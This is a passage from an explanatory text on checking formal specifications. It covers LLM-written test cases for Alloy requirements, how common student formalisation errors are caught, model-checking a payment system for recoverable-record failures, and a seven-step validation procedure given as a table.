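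**Tests from a separate source** can catch mistakes in a specification without the need to ask a person each time. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write examples from English requirements before it saw any attempt to formalise them. The specifications were in Alloy, a language for describing how things such as people and courses are related. About 96% of the examples were valid, and a set of 258 cost less than four dollars.

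Many students on a university course formalised the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses" as "No professor is enrolled in a course". Their version is unsound, because it excludes a professor who is also a student, and incomplete, because it allows someone who is neither. Tests that enrol only a student who isn't a professor and a professor who isn't a student don't reveal the mistake. The tests have to include at least one of the other two cases.

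Larger sets of examples caught many more of the wrong specifications that students had written. The tests missed an average of 38.1% of them with one valid and one invalid example per requirement, and 6.4% with five of each. These figures cover only requirements for which every example was correct, so they leave out some of the hardest requirements.

GPT-5 misread the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues" in all three runs. It took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the teachers meant professors who teach a course together. Students had produced 312 different wrong versions of the same sentence. Here, AI-written tests would reinforce a common misunderstanding, so somebody has to ask what the sentence means.

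**Proving expected consequences** can expose a fault even when a model matches every recording. Dubray's payment model reproduced the code's behaviour, including its mistakes. Dubray then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to test conditions that any payment system should meet. One was that the system must have kept a record it can recover from if the payment company has taken the money but the till shows the payment as declined or cancelled.

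The model checker found a way to break this rule. If a staff member cancels while the payment request is still on its way, there is nothing to cancel yet. The request then arrives, and the customer pays by card. The customer has been charged, but the till shows a cancelled payment and has no record to investigate. The audit found seven gaps in how the system handled failures, and Dubray reproduced three of them by running the original code with the emulator.

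Conditions of this kind hold even in a system where nothing happens, which is the weakness that Haiku's spinlock revealed. Each one therefore needs a second condition that requires something to happen. For the hotel, "no guest pays twice" should be paired with "a guest with a valid card can complete a booking".

### A procedure

The tester should first collect examples from the requirements, from the people who wrote them or from an independent system, without looking at the code. These examples provide the correct results for the checks below.

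| Check | If the specification fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try ordinary inputs, and a program that does nothing | It excludes valid inputs or accepts a useless program | It avoids these two mistakes, but may still be very weak |
| 2. Try correct results, including different correct results for the same input | It is unsound, unless the example is wrong | It is sound on these examples; nothing follows about completeness |
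| 3. Try wrong results: small changes, missing parts and likely misunderstandings | It is incomplete, unless the result is acceptable after all | It catches these mistakes; the share it rejects is not the probability that it is right |
| 4. Prove expected consequences, and look for counterexamples | A counterexample shows that the specification or the expectation is wrong; a failed proof alone is inconclusive | The consequence holds for everything the specification covers; others may not |
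| 5. Compare it with recordings, a reference or a second specification | At least one side is wrong, the harness is at fault, or the requirement allows both | The two agree where the tester compared them, but may share a mistake |
| 6. Show someone who knows the purpose the examples on which candidate specifications differ | The person's answer shows which candidates to correct | The specification matches the person's intention on these examples |
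| 7. List the inputs and effects that the specification leaves out | Each important omission needs its own test or an addition to the specification | Nobody has found an important omission, though one may exist |

After each correction, the tester should repeat the earlier checks, because a change that makes a specification reject more wrong results can also make it reject correct ones.
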